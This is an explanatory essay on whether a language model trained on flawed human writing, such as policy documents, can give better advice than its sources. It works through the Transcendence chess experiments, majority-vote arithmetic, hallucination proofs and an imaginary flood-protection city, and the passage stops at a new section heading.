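# Whether a model trained on policy documents and human thought can exceed the quality of its training data

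## The claim that a model cannot be better than its training text

A language model, the kind of computer program behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of human writing, called its training data, which includes novels, websites and computer code, as well as statutes, court judgments, official reports and arguments about what governments ought to do. Some of this writing is wrong, some of it contradicts the rest, and much that matters was never written down. People nevertheless ask models for advice on government and organisational policy, which raises the question of whether that advice can be better than the flawed documents the models learned from.

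Researchers disagree about whether a model can be better than its training text, and about how far learning from text can go. David Silver, a prominent researcher, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build AI that learns from its own experience instead of from human data. Some researchers at DeepMind and many at Anthropic and OpenAI still expect much more progress from language models, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*.

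### How a model learns from text

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses the most text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines language models by the kind of task used in this stage, which is predicting a word or character from the text around it. *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, gives an example. A hospital report describes a patient with confusion and tremors and then gives the result of a blood test for ammonia. Suppose the model, predicting the next word, gives "elevated" a probability of 70 percent and "normal" 20 percent, and the report continues with "normal". Training then slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that fix its behaviour) so that "normal" would have been a little more probable.

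The training procedure adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual word. Here the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the word had been "elevated", it would have been −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. The model is scored only on how well it predicted what the doctor typed, and nobody marks whether the word was true or wise.

After pretraining, a model is good at continuing documents but unreliable at answering questions, so developers train it further. This later stage, called post-training, uses example answers, ratings in which people pick the better of two answers, or measured results, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly. Pretraining and training on example answers are both imitation, meaning that they train the model to give the outputs its sources would give, with no separate measure of whether those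 outputs are good. Ratings and measured results add such a measure, and much of the disagreement is about how good it is.

A trained model produces a list of probabilities, and the software around it uses them to choose a word. The software can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case "elevated" comes up 70 times in 100. It can also favour the most probable word by lowering a setting called temperature (τ), a method known as low-temperature sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At τ = 1 nothing changes. At τ = 0.5 the odds of "elevated" over "normal" go from 3.5 to 1 to about 12 to 1, and as τ approaches zero the model gives its most probable answer practically every time. This makes the model consistent but not necessarily right. On the ammonia question, it would have made the model give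 the wrong answer consistently.

### The inheritance argument

The case that a model must share the faults of its sources has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Training makes the model reproduce text that people wrote.
2. What people have written about policy contradicts itself, contains errors and leaves things out.
3. Nothing in the training rewards the model for improving on that text.
4. So the model's policy advice will have the same contradictions, errors and omissions.

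Bender and her co-authors gave the best-known statement of the first two premises when GPT-3 was among the largest models. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings together forms of words based on how likely they are to occur together, with no reference to meaning. They also examined who wrote the training text. GPT-2's developers had gathered its text by following links posted on Reddit, where a 2016 survey had found that 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors put the share of women and girls at 8.8 to 15 percent. Social movements that the press ignores barely appear in the data. Bender and her colleagues concluded that models would reproduce and even amplify the biases in their input, and that institutions relying on them risked "value-lock", in which technology entrenches older social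 attitudes. Most of their evidence concerns stereotypes and abusive language, so applying their conclusion to flood budgets or grant rules is reasonable but goes beyond most of what they studied.

A blunter version weakens the argument. In a lecture covered by The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Chance is a poor explanation for a model's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The inheritance argument doesn't depend on chance either. A program that faithfully copied a sound textbook would be right about as often as the textbook, because its source was sound.

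The strongest current form of the claim accepts that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a decent standard. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) grants this, but warns that a model trained on human thought and expert answers may also "inherit fallacious methods of thought". (Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the training of a system by trial and error towards a reward.) A model trained on the texts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits in things, one trained on the texts of 1,000 years ago by God, and one trained on the texts of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles in the light of what they observed. The paper argues that a system without such contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber"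 of existing knowledge, however sophisticated it is.

In post-training, a human rater can reward an answer that is better than anything in the training text, but Silver and Sutton think the rater's judgment then usually becomes the limit. The rater judges the answer before anyone has acted on it, so the model cannot discover a strategy that the rater underrates. Suppose every expert who rates flood plans favors walls. They will give a plan to buy out the lowest-lying houses poor marks whether or not it would have worked, and the model will learn to stop proposing it.

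Sutton went further when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed him on the third premise in *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that language models learn what a person did in a given situation, with the implication that they should do the same. He argued that "there's no ground truth" in this set-up, because nothing defines the right thing to say and the model gets no feedback afterwards on whether it said it. Patel objected that predicting the next word is itself a goal. Sutton disagreed, arguing that a system doesn't change anything in the world by predicting words.

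More examples do not obviously help either. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on post-training by reinforcement learning, discusses a model that must learn when one web search is enough and when to search again. The decision depends on the question, the results so far and the information the model already has, and no set of demonstrations can cover every such situation. Even if one could, the paper argues, a model that imitated the demonstrations perfectly would only match the person or stronger model that produced them.

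### The counterargument

Those who reject the conclusion seldom dispute that human writing is full of faults. They dispute what follows from training on it.

If Anyone Builds It first argues that predicting text well takes knowledge of whatever the text is about. The doctor in the ammonia example only had to write down a laboratory result, while the model had to guess it from the symptoms, which is harder. The book presents this harder task as the reason a model can come to make some diagnoses better than most doctors. Sutton rejects the inference. He told Patel that people have a model of the world, and that a program that mimics people's words has only learned what people would say. Each position seems to fit a different kind of sentence, and policy documents contain many of both kinds. Predicting a record of something that happened, such as a river level or the price of a contract, means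 predicting the event, but the best prediction of a written judgment is whatever its author would have concluded, mistakes included.

Training text also has many authors, though people who make the inheritance argument tend to speak as if it had one. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, point out that a language model learns to mimic a group of people with different abilities and biases, and a group can do better than any of its members. Their mistakes may cancel out, each may know things that the others don't, and two of them may be able to work out together what neither could alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a chess model only on games between players rated up to 1,000, and at low temperature it played at around 1,500. A model trained on games between players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, so the effect occurs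 only under some conditions.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes an experiment in which a standard transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learned the rule for a task on which blending known examples provably could not succeed. This removes one reason for believing that a model cannot be better than its training text, which is the suspicion that models can only recombine patterns they have already met, whatever the data. The result shows what the architecture can compute. The paper leaves open whether any particular language model learns rules this way, and the result is not evidence that a model can spot a bad assumption in a drainage report.

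The third premise is the weakest of the three because it no longer describes current practice. Developers do train models on measured results, and such training strengthens whatever works, wherever the idea came from. In Go, a program reached superhuman strength without any human games. Sutton himself made an exception for mathematics, where a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Silver and Sutton wrote their paper to argue for training on the consequences of actions. They and their opponents agree that a model needs some such signal to go far beyond what people know, but they disagree about whether human text is a good place to start. Patel suggested that it gives a model reasonable first attempts, which experience can then improve. Sutton replied that researchers who begin with human knowledge have always ended up locked into it.

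Neither side claims certainty. Silver and Sutton say that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. If Anyone Builds It claims only that training on human text is not a fundamental barrier, and it acknowledges that nobody knows whether language models in particular will learn to automate science.

### Four meanings of "exceed"

Part of the quarrel is about a word. Suppose that three people sit a test of twenty questions, ten on floods and ten on law. A hydrologist gets nine of the flood questions right and four of the legal ones. A lawyer gets four and nine. A generalist gets five of each. The totals are 13, 13 and 10, and two questions, one in each field, defeat all three of them. A model that has learned from their writings could "exceed" them in any of these senses:

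- **Better than the typical author.** The average total is 12, so 13 will do.
- **Better than the best single author.** This takes 14. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence and define it as R(model) > max R(author), where R is the average score on a chosen set of test questions and the maximum runs over all the authors.
- **Better than the best available answer on each question.** Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 18 by taking the hydrologist's answers on floods and the lawyer's on law. To beat that, the model must get right a question that all three got wrong. Say that one of the two can be answered by putting a measurement from the hydrologist's report together with a clause from the lawyer's memorandum, which nobody had thought to do. A model that does it scores 19.
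- **Better than anything in the whole body of text.** The last question depends on a fact that nobody recorded and that does not follow from anything they did record. A score of 20 that owes nothing to luck needs information from somewhere else.

A model can also do worse than the typical author, and that is what Bender and colleagues feared when they wrote of amplified bias.

Most of the optimists' evidence is about whether a model can beat the best single author of its training text. The chess result is defined that way. The chatbot that Abreu and colleagues describe is equally at home in cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky, a range no one person has, but a specialist may still beat it in each field. Silver and Sutton set a higher standard: new theorems and scientific breakthroughs beyond present human understanding. These two examples also differ, because a theorem follows from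 axioms already in print, while the move from Newton to quantum mechanics needed experiments that nobody had yet run. So a person who cites the chess model and a person who cites the physics of 300 years ago can both be right, because they mean different things by "better than its training text".

Sometimes the conflict is real. *What Broke & Why* puts the ceiling at the level of the demonstrator, and the chess model passed that level. The word "perfectly" reconciles the two. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, a model that reproduces its sources exactly cannot beat the best of them. Their chess model beat its best sources only at low temperature, when it was no longer reproducing them exactly.

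### Five kinds of flaw in one city's documents

The term "flawed" needs the same analysis. An imaginary city on a river has thirty years of documents about flood protection: engineers' reports, budgets, ordinances, council minutes and letters from residents. A model learns about the city from these documents, and the council then asks it what to do. The documents have five flaws.

(a) Scattered arithmetic errors differ from author to author, so they do not reinforce one another. One report adds embankment costs of 4.1, 3.6 and 2.8 million and gets 11.5 million instead of 10.5 million. Another counts a street of houses twice.

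**(b) Two conflicting rules.** A 2014 ordinance offers a flood-proofing grant to every household whose ground floor is below a certain height. A 2019 guidance note limits the grant to homeowners. A tenant in a riverside basement qualifies under the ordinance but not under the note.

**(c) An uncounted cost.** The proposed flood wall would keep the river out but also trap rainwater behind it, so someone would have to pay for pumps for as long as the wall stands. No document mentions pumps. This is a gap, something true or important that the data never states.

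**(d) A wrong assumption that every author shares.** All the reports assume that a flood high enough to reach the town hall has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year. They all took the figure from one old study, and the true chance is now 1 in 30. Over a thirty-year mortgage, the risk of at least one such flood is therefore 64 percent rather than 26 percent. Every new report that repeats the old figure makes it look better supported.

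**(e) Councillors disagree about whom to protect first.** Some want the wall to start at the port, which pays much of the city's tax. Others want it to start at the old quarter, where poorer tenants live in basements. They could agree on every number and still disagree about where to start. The port's managers have also written far more of the documents than the tenants have, so the amount of text on each side is a poor guide to the strength of its claim.

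The second premise of the inheritance argument groups all these flaws under one description, and the conclusion treats them as a single inheritance. But each flaw needs a different remedy, because the information needed to correct it is in a different place. The bad sums can be corrected from the figures on the same page. The documents contain two answers about the grant, and how often each appears does not determine which has legal force. The pumps do not appear in the documents at all. The documents all give the same frequency for floods, and it is wrong. The question of the port and the old quarter may have no single correct answer.

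A model can also exceed its training text in one sense while repeating some kinds of flaw from it. A model that got every sum right but kept the 1 in 100 figure could well give better advice than any one author in the city's files, but it would still recommend a wall that was too low.

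## What predicting human text rewards

Zhang and colleagues expressed the core of the inheritance argument in a short mathematical result. The result is exact, so anyone who thinks a model can beat its sources has to find an assumption that doesn't hold.

### Why copying mistakes lowers the penalty

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average penalty over the whole text, a quantity called cross-entropy. Suppose that the possible answers y turn up in the text with frequencies q(y), and that the model gives them probabilities p(y). The cross-entropy is

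H(q, p) = −Σ q(y) ln p(y),

where Σ means adding up over all the answers. In words, it is the penalty for each answer, weighted by how often that answer occurs.

If seven in ten of the imaginary city's reports give the correct total for the embankment costs, 10.5 million, and the other three give 11.5 million, a model that assigns these totals probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61. A model that adds the costs correctly and gives the right total a probability of 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because it is penalized heavily on the reports with the wrong total. Cross-entropy is always lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. So unless something earlier in a report indicates that its author can't add, training favors a model that gets the sum wrong as often as the engineers do.

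### Why a perfect imitator cannot beat its best author

Zhang and colleagues imagine k authors. Write f_i(y|x) for the probability that author i gives answer y to question x. If a randomly chosen author answers each question, the text as a whole contains answers in the proportions

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x),

which is called the mixture of the authors. A reward r(x, y) scores each answer, for instance 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model never sees these scores in training. As before, R is the average reward over a set of test questions, and transcendence means that R(f̂) > max R(f_i), where f̂ is the trained model.

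Their Proposition 1 states that if a model simply draws its answers from what it has learned, at least one author does as well as the model or better, for any set of authors and any test. The proof takes four steps.

1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the text. With unlimited data and no limit on what the model can represent, training therefore gives f̂ = f̄.
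2. Drawing an answer from f̄ amounts to picking an author at random and giving that author's answer. The model's expected score on a question is therefore the mean of the authors' expected scores on it.
3. The same holds for the whole test, so R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i).
4. A mean cannot be larger than the largest number that goes into it.

If two authors score 60 and 80 on a test of 100 questions, the model's expected score is 70, even if they know different things. Suppose both know 40 of the answers, the first author alone knows another 20, and the second alone knows the remaining 40, so together they know all 100. The model gets the 40 shared questions right and, on average, half of the other 60, for a total of 70.

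The second author could also have written three quarters of the text on every subject. The model would then score 75, still short of 80. To do better, the balance between the authors has to change from question to question, and it has to change in the right direction. Abreu and colleagues worked out the condition for two authors, a and b. If g(a|x) is the share of the text on question x that a wrote, transcendence by this route requires

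E[(r_x(f_a) − r_x(f_b)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x))] > 0,

where r_x is an author's expected score on question x and E means the average over the test. Roughly, each author must write more about what he or she knows better.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient. In the example with 60 one-sided questions, suppose the author who knows the answer wrote 60 percent of the text on each. The model then scores 40 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, which beats the average author but not the best one. It matches the best author when that share is two thirds, and at 90 percent it scores 94.

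Lawyers write more about law than hydrologists do, so the assumption that all authors are equally likely is plainly false for a large body of text, and this imbalance helps the model. A city's own files may help less. If the people with the most to gain from a wall write the most about walls, whether or not they know the most, the product in the formula can turn negative, in which case the imitator does worse than the authors' average.

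The proof also assumes that nobody interferes with the sampling. Low-temperature sampling breaks that assumption, which is how the chess model surpassed its sources. Zhang and colleagues mention another way to surpass them. Decision Transformer learned from records labeled with the result each achieved, so its users could ask for a better result than any record contained. The remaining assumption is that the model fits the text perfectly. No real model does, and the imperfect fit can raise or lower the quality of its output.

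### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Proposition 1 covers the answers a perfect imitator gives, but not what a system must be able to do to give them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book that *If Anyone Builds It* supplements, took up that question in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). GPTs are OpenAI's family of language models.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves. The writer can multiply 101 by 103 and type "10,403, 101, 103", but a model reading from left to right sees 10,403 first and has to factor it to predict the next two numbers. Multiplying is easy, while factoring large numbers is so hard that common forms of encryption depend on the difficulty. Yudkowsky did not expect GPT to factor the products of large primes. He used the example to argue that a model that predicts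 text is not necessarily limited to the ability of the text's writer.

Less artificial cases, such as the doctor's ammonia result, work the same way. People also spend days polishing an essay that a model must predict on the first attempt. Yudkowsky applied this to mistakes too, arguing that you need to know a person very well to predict which errors they will make, and that an actress can play a careless clerk convincingly without being careless.

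Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop training on human ratings, agreed in the first comment under the essay that GPT is best thought of as a predictor, and that in the limit it would become much smarter than a person. But he did not think we could learn much from the difficulty of the task, because a system can keep improving at prediction almost indefinitely and GPT was nowhere near that limit. An analogy in the discussion is a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is extremely hard, but a program that has learned nothing can still win a third of the time by picking at random.

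Christiano considered it an open question whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people will say, or by predicting what people will say. He suggested asking a model how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict a person reasoning step by step about the same question, and comparing the forecasts. If the second method gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take. He thought each method was better in some respects. Where the ability comes from copying, the inheritance argument still applies, because a model can copy bad steps as easily as good ones.

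Another commenter raised the objection that matters most for policy documents, which concerns systematic errors. Random errors are more or less unpredictable, so a model gains little by learning them. But a systematic error can be predicted, and running the process that produced it is often the method that takes the least computation. The 1 in 100 flood figure in the city's reports is a systematic error. A model can predict it perfectly by repeating it, without representing the true chance.

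Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to refute the claim that training on human text cannot lead beyond human ability, and his critic agreed that the claim was wrong. Refuting that claim does not show how capable any given model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* takes a compatible view, arguing that people also predict what they will sense next, so calling a system a predictor does not settle how well it thinks.

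### People are worse at the task than small models

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people with language models at guessing the next token, a word or part of a word, in random passages of web text. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses and saw the right answer after each one. They were right 29 percent of the time, against 56 percent for GPT-3 on the same text. Even the smallest model tested, with 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant. Practice hardly helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy stayed between 26 and 32 percent.

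Some of the gap arises because the text was split into pieces that are natural units for a model but not for a person. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

Models also learn to spread probability over all the possible continuations, so a second experiment tested how well people do this. The measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy in bits. A perplexity of 20 means that the predictor is as uncertain as if it faced 20 equally likely options. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so 54 participants saw two candidate tokens, one from the real text and one from a small model, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. The estimated human perplexity was worse than that of the smallest version of GPT-2. This result is less certain than the first because it rests on 120 passages, some participants found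 the scoring confusing, and people are bad at stating calibrated probabilities on any subject.

Neither experiment shows that the models reasoned better than the players. GPT-2 won even though it wrote much less coherent text than people do. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, using any clue that shifts the odds. Many of those clues have nothing to do with good judgment. A model trained on the city's files lowers its penalty by learning that one councillor always writes "going forward", and this may lower it more than learning how rainwater collects behind a wall.

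### Structure that the source did not contain

The primes example suggests that a model can learn something its source never used. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a way to measure this. Imagine sending someone a dataset in as few bits as possible. You first send a program P that assigns probabilities to the data, and then the extra bits needed to pin down the actual data X. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, choose the one, P*, that minimizes the total

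|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits. Epiplexity is the length of P*. It measures the structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract. The second term, evaluated for P*, measures whatever still looks random to that learner. A string of random digits has almost no epiplexity, because no program helps to predict it. The pattern 010101 has almost none either, because a tiny program is enough. For a neural network, a rough estimate is the area between the curve of its falling penalty during training and the level at which the curve ends.

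The time limit is essential because a learner with unlimited computing time could work through the process that generated the data and would need no other structure. A learner with less time may need methods that the generating process never used. Finzi and colleagues illustrate this with a murder mystery. The novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, but a reader has to reason backward from the clues to predict the name.

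One of their experiments reproduces this situation with eight symbols.

1. A program draws up a random table that gives, for each symbol, the chances of what comes after it.
2. The program writes a sequence of 512 symbols. At each step it looks up the current symbol in the table and draws the next one.
3. It deletes the table's entries for some of the symbols, then outputs the damaged table followed by the sequence.
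4. A model trains on many such outputs, each with a new table. When the current symbol's entry is visible, the model can look it up, as the program did. When the entry is missing, the model has to estimate it from the sequence so far. If symbol C has been followed by A six times and by D twice, A is the best bet.

When only some entries were missing, the model's final penalty matched the theoretical value for a learner that uses both lookup and counting. Its epiplexity was also higher than with a complete table or no table. The model acquired a counting procedure because it could not predict well without one, even though the program that generated the data contains no such procedure.

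This does not contradict Proposition 1, because the model still cannot produce better sequences of symbols than the program does. But it has gained a method for estimating a missing table, which could be useful on a different task. There is some evidence of such transfer in chess. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same games written in two orders, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Putting the position first made the text harder to predict and gave higher epiplexity. After further training, models from both orders solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained with the position first were clearly better at judging which side had the better position.

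In a harder version of the missing-information experiment, however, the computation needed to work backward grew exponentially with the number of hidden digits, so a model learns such a method only when it has enough compute. Finzi and colleagues also stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee good performance on a particular task, because the structure a model has learned may be irrelevant to it. A public inquiry's report, like the murder mystery, presents the evidence first and the findings last, and predicting many such reports could plausibly teach a model to weigh evidence. But the model would learn to weigh it as inquiries do, including any shared tendency to believe the wrong witnesses.

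### How a model falls below its data

A model can also be less reliable than the text it learned from, even if that text contains no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Researchers call such confident inventions hallucinations.

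Birthdays have no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has read. Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training data concern people whose birthday appears there just once. By a rule that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items that appear only once in a sample estimates how much the sample has missed, so roughly 20 percent of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The model has learned the form of a birthday, so it answers with a plausible date, though 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that has only been pretrained should hallucinate on at least about this share of such questions. With a hundred million training examples and perfect calibration, their formula gives a minimum of about 18 percent.

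The general proof compares writing statements with marking them. Turn the model into a marker by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability, and test it on an equal mix of true statements and random false ones. Then

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in marking − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the probabilities the model gives statements and how often such statements occur. A model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will write some false ones.

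A model could avoid inventing answers by being badly calibrated, for instance by always answering "I don't know". But it would then predict the training text very poorly, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, reached the same conclusion about calibrated models for training data free of factual errors. It also noted that post-training tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise returns "I don't know" never invents anything, so invention isn't inevitable for every system.

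Proposition 1 assumes a perfect fit, which makes the imitator look better than it would be in practice. A model that matched error-free text exactly would make no errors, but it would need an impossible amount of data. Policy files are also full of facts that appear once and follow no pattern, such as the price of a contract, the number of a clause or the title of a consultant's report. The clerk who wrote down the clause number had the ordinance to copy from, while a model answering from memory may know only what clause numbers look like. Any errors the model copies from the files add to these, although post-training removes some of the common misconceptions.

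Post-training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined scored answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a better expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one point, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90 percent likely to be correct. A model that was never trained on the clause number would then score best by answering "I don't know".

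## Averaging and combining the work of many authors

At low temperature, a model can outperform every author in its training data because it favors the majority's answer over any one author's mistakes. Abreu and colleagues call this denoising. They describe two other ways a model can outperform its authors: selection, in which it follows different authors on different subjects, and what they call generalization, in which it combines facts from different authors to answer a question that none of them could answer alone.

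### Why the most probable answer is a majority vote

Suppose five authors have answered the same yes/no question, three with "yes" and two with "no". A model that fits their text exactly gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, the share of authors who said it. At temperature 1 the model answers "yes" 60 percent of the time, and as the temperature approaches zero, that rises to 100 percent. Zhang and colleagues prove that in this limit the model gives the most common answer, choosing at random if several tie. Nobody has to program this majority vote, because the model learns each answer's share when it learns to predict the text.

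To see what voting gains, let each author be right on 60 percent of questions, with mistakes that are independent of one another. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

If five authors are each right 60 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 68.3 percent of the time. With 25 such authors, the vote is right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101, about 98 percent. Voting lowers accuracy when each author is wrong more often than right. If five authors are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 31.7 percent of the time.

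Shared mistakes limit how much voting can help. If all the authors give the same wrong answer to 20 percent of the questions, their majority can be right on at most 80 percent, however many authors there are. This limit is hard to notice in a small group. If five authors still average 60 percent, they must be right on 75 percent of the remaining questions, and their majority is then right on 71.7 percent overall, slightly more than when their mistakes were independent. But with 101 authors, the majority is right on only 80 percent of the questions, compared with 98 percent when mistakes are independent. The authors are also unanimous wherever they share the mistake, so the model is most confident on those questions even though it is certain to get them wrong.

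Yes/no questions are the hardest case for a vote, since everyone who is mistaken gives the same wrong answer. When a question has many possible wrong answers, a vote can produce the right one even if the authors are usually mistaken. Suppose 100 people name the town where someone was born. Twenty are right, and the other eighty split evenly among forty wrong towns. The right town wins with twenty votes, while each wrong town gets two.

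Abreu and colleagues tested this with simulated authors. They took the structure of a database of real facts and replaced the names with invented ones, which could not have appeared in any model's earlier training data. The resulting network had about 25,000 people, places and things, connected by 54,500 facts, such as that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss. Each simulated author had a copy of the network in which every fact had a fixed chance, called the author's coverage, of being correct. A program made the other facts wrong by swapping in a different name of the same kind, such as another place. The researchers trained GPT-2 on ten million paragraphs produced by the simulated authors, then tested how well it completed the facts. With 100 authors at a coverage of 20 percent, the model got more than 80 percent of the facts right at temperature zero. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed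 close to that of the simulated authors, as Proposition 1 predicts.

A model can even correct a single careless author. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 3 describes one who knows every answer but picks at random a fraction ρ of the time:

f_ρ(y|x) = ρ/|Y| + (1 − ρ) f*(y|x),

where f* is an author who never errs and |Y| is the number of possible answers. With five possible answers, one of them right, and ρ = 0.8, the author gives the right answer 36 percent of the time and each wrong one 16 percent. The right answer is still the most probable, so a low-temperature model trained on this author alone is always right. This depends on the mistakes being truly random. An author with a habit of making one particular mistake would pass it on.

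Their Proposition 2 states that a model beats the best author at every temperature below some threshold if and only if its most probable answers beat the best author. So a single trial at temperature zero shows whether a vote can help on a given test.

### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues used chess ratings, which measure skill without relying on anyone's opinion. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters each on games from the website Lichess, whose records for January to October 2023 contain about a billion games. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500. The training data included the written moves and result of each game, but not the board, the players' ratings or the rules. The models therefore proposed some illegal moves, and a model that failed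 to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

The researchers rated each model from 300 games against weaker settings of Stockfish, a strong chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at around 1,500, 500 and 200 points above the best players they had learned from, respectively. The paper also gives a rating of about 1,450 for the first model, so these ratings are approximate. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the best players it had learned from.

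Most of the gain came from a few positions. In 100 games by the first model, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of its average chance of winning from 37.8 to 39.95 percent. In some positions the improvement was more than five percentage points. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6 percent of the time, up from 22.6 percent. This fits the idea of a vote, because weak players make reasonable moves for much of a game and then blunder, but not all in the same place.

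It is hard to call this a vote, however, because almost every position after about the fifteenth move is new, so the training games contain no moves from it to count. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model treats similar positions alike, and they show that its internal representations group similar positions together. This evidence is suggestive but not a direct test. Policy questions raise the same difficulty, since two cities seldom ask exactly the same one.

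The third model failed to play better than 1,500. Zhang and colleagues think its training games were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1,000 may be like a player rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1,500 is not like a player rated 2,000 who does. To check, they measured how much players' choices varied in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Variety fell as the rating limit rose, as their explanation requires. But the check covers only common positions, mostly openings and endgames. The experiment also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that 1,500 may be close to the limit for a model of this size playing without a board. That would explain why the first two models ended up at about the same strength despite learning from players of different strength.

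Zhang and colleagues also tested language models of 163 million to 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages, and the models scored better at lower temperatures. This shows that a low temperature helps outside chess, but nobody compared the models with the people who wrote their training text. The researchers describe their main result as "just denoising of errors" and say it is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not have devised.

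### Votes among people and among models

An organization can also hold a vote openly, by putting the same question to several reviewers. Pinterest, an image-sharing site, has to measure how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models at this job. It scores both against labels from subject specialists, a reference set that Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*.

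The score was F1, which combines the share of flagged posts that break the rules with the share of rule-breaking posts that the reviewer flags. The table gives the difference in F1, in percentage points, from a single review by a trained non-specialist.

| Reviewer | Rule area A | Rule area B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three people | +3.4 | +2.7 |
| Majority of three model reviews | −1.8 | −0.6 |
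| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| GPT-5.4 alone (high-reasoning setting) | −3.8 | −4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | −8.8 | −4.1 |

A vote among three people did better than one person, but a vote among three model reviews did worse than one person and worse than Gemini alone. If the panel was the three models in the table, as the paper's discussion suggests, the vote still beat their average score, which was −4.1 in the first area and −2.1 in the second. A vote gives every reviewer the same weight, so two weaker reviewers can overrule a better one. The models may also have shared some mistakes because they learned from much of the same text, but the study did not measure this.

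Dobi and colleagues emphasize a different advantage of the panel. In area A, it flagged harmless posts less often than the single human reviewer and caught more violations than the two models that were equally cautious. In both areas, though, the specialists' labels count as correct by definition, so the study can show that a vote gets closer to the specialists but not that it beats them.

A vote across the imaginary city's files corrects the scattered arithmetic errors. If seven reports in ten give the embankment total as 10.5 million, a model at low temperature gives that figure every time. But if a total appears in only one report, the model repeats it, because there are no other figures to outvote it. Voting also doesn't correct the flood frequency, which every report gives as 1 in 100, or add the option of pumps, which no report proposes.

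### Following the right author on each subject

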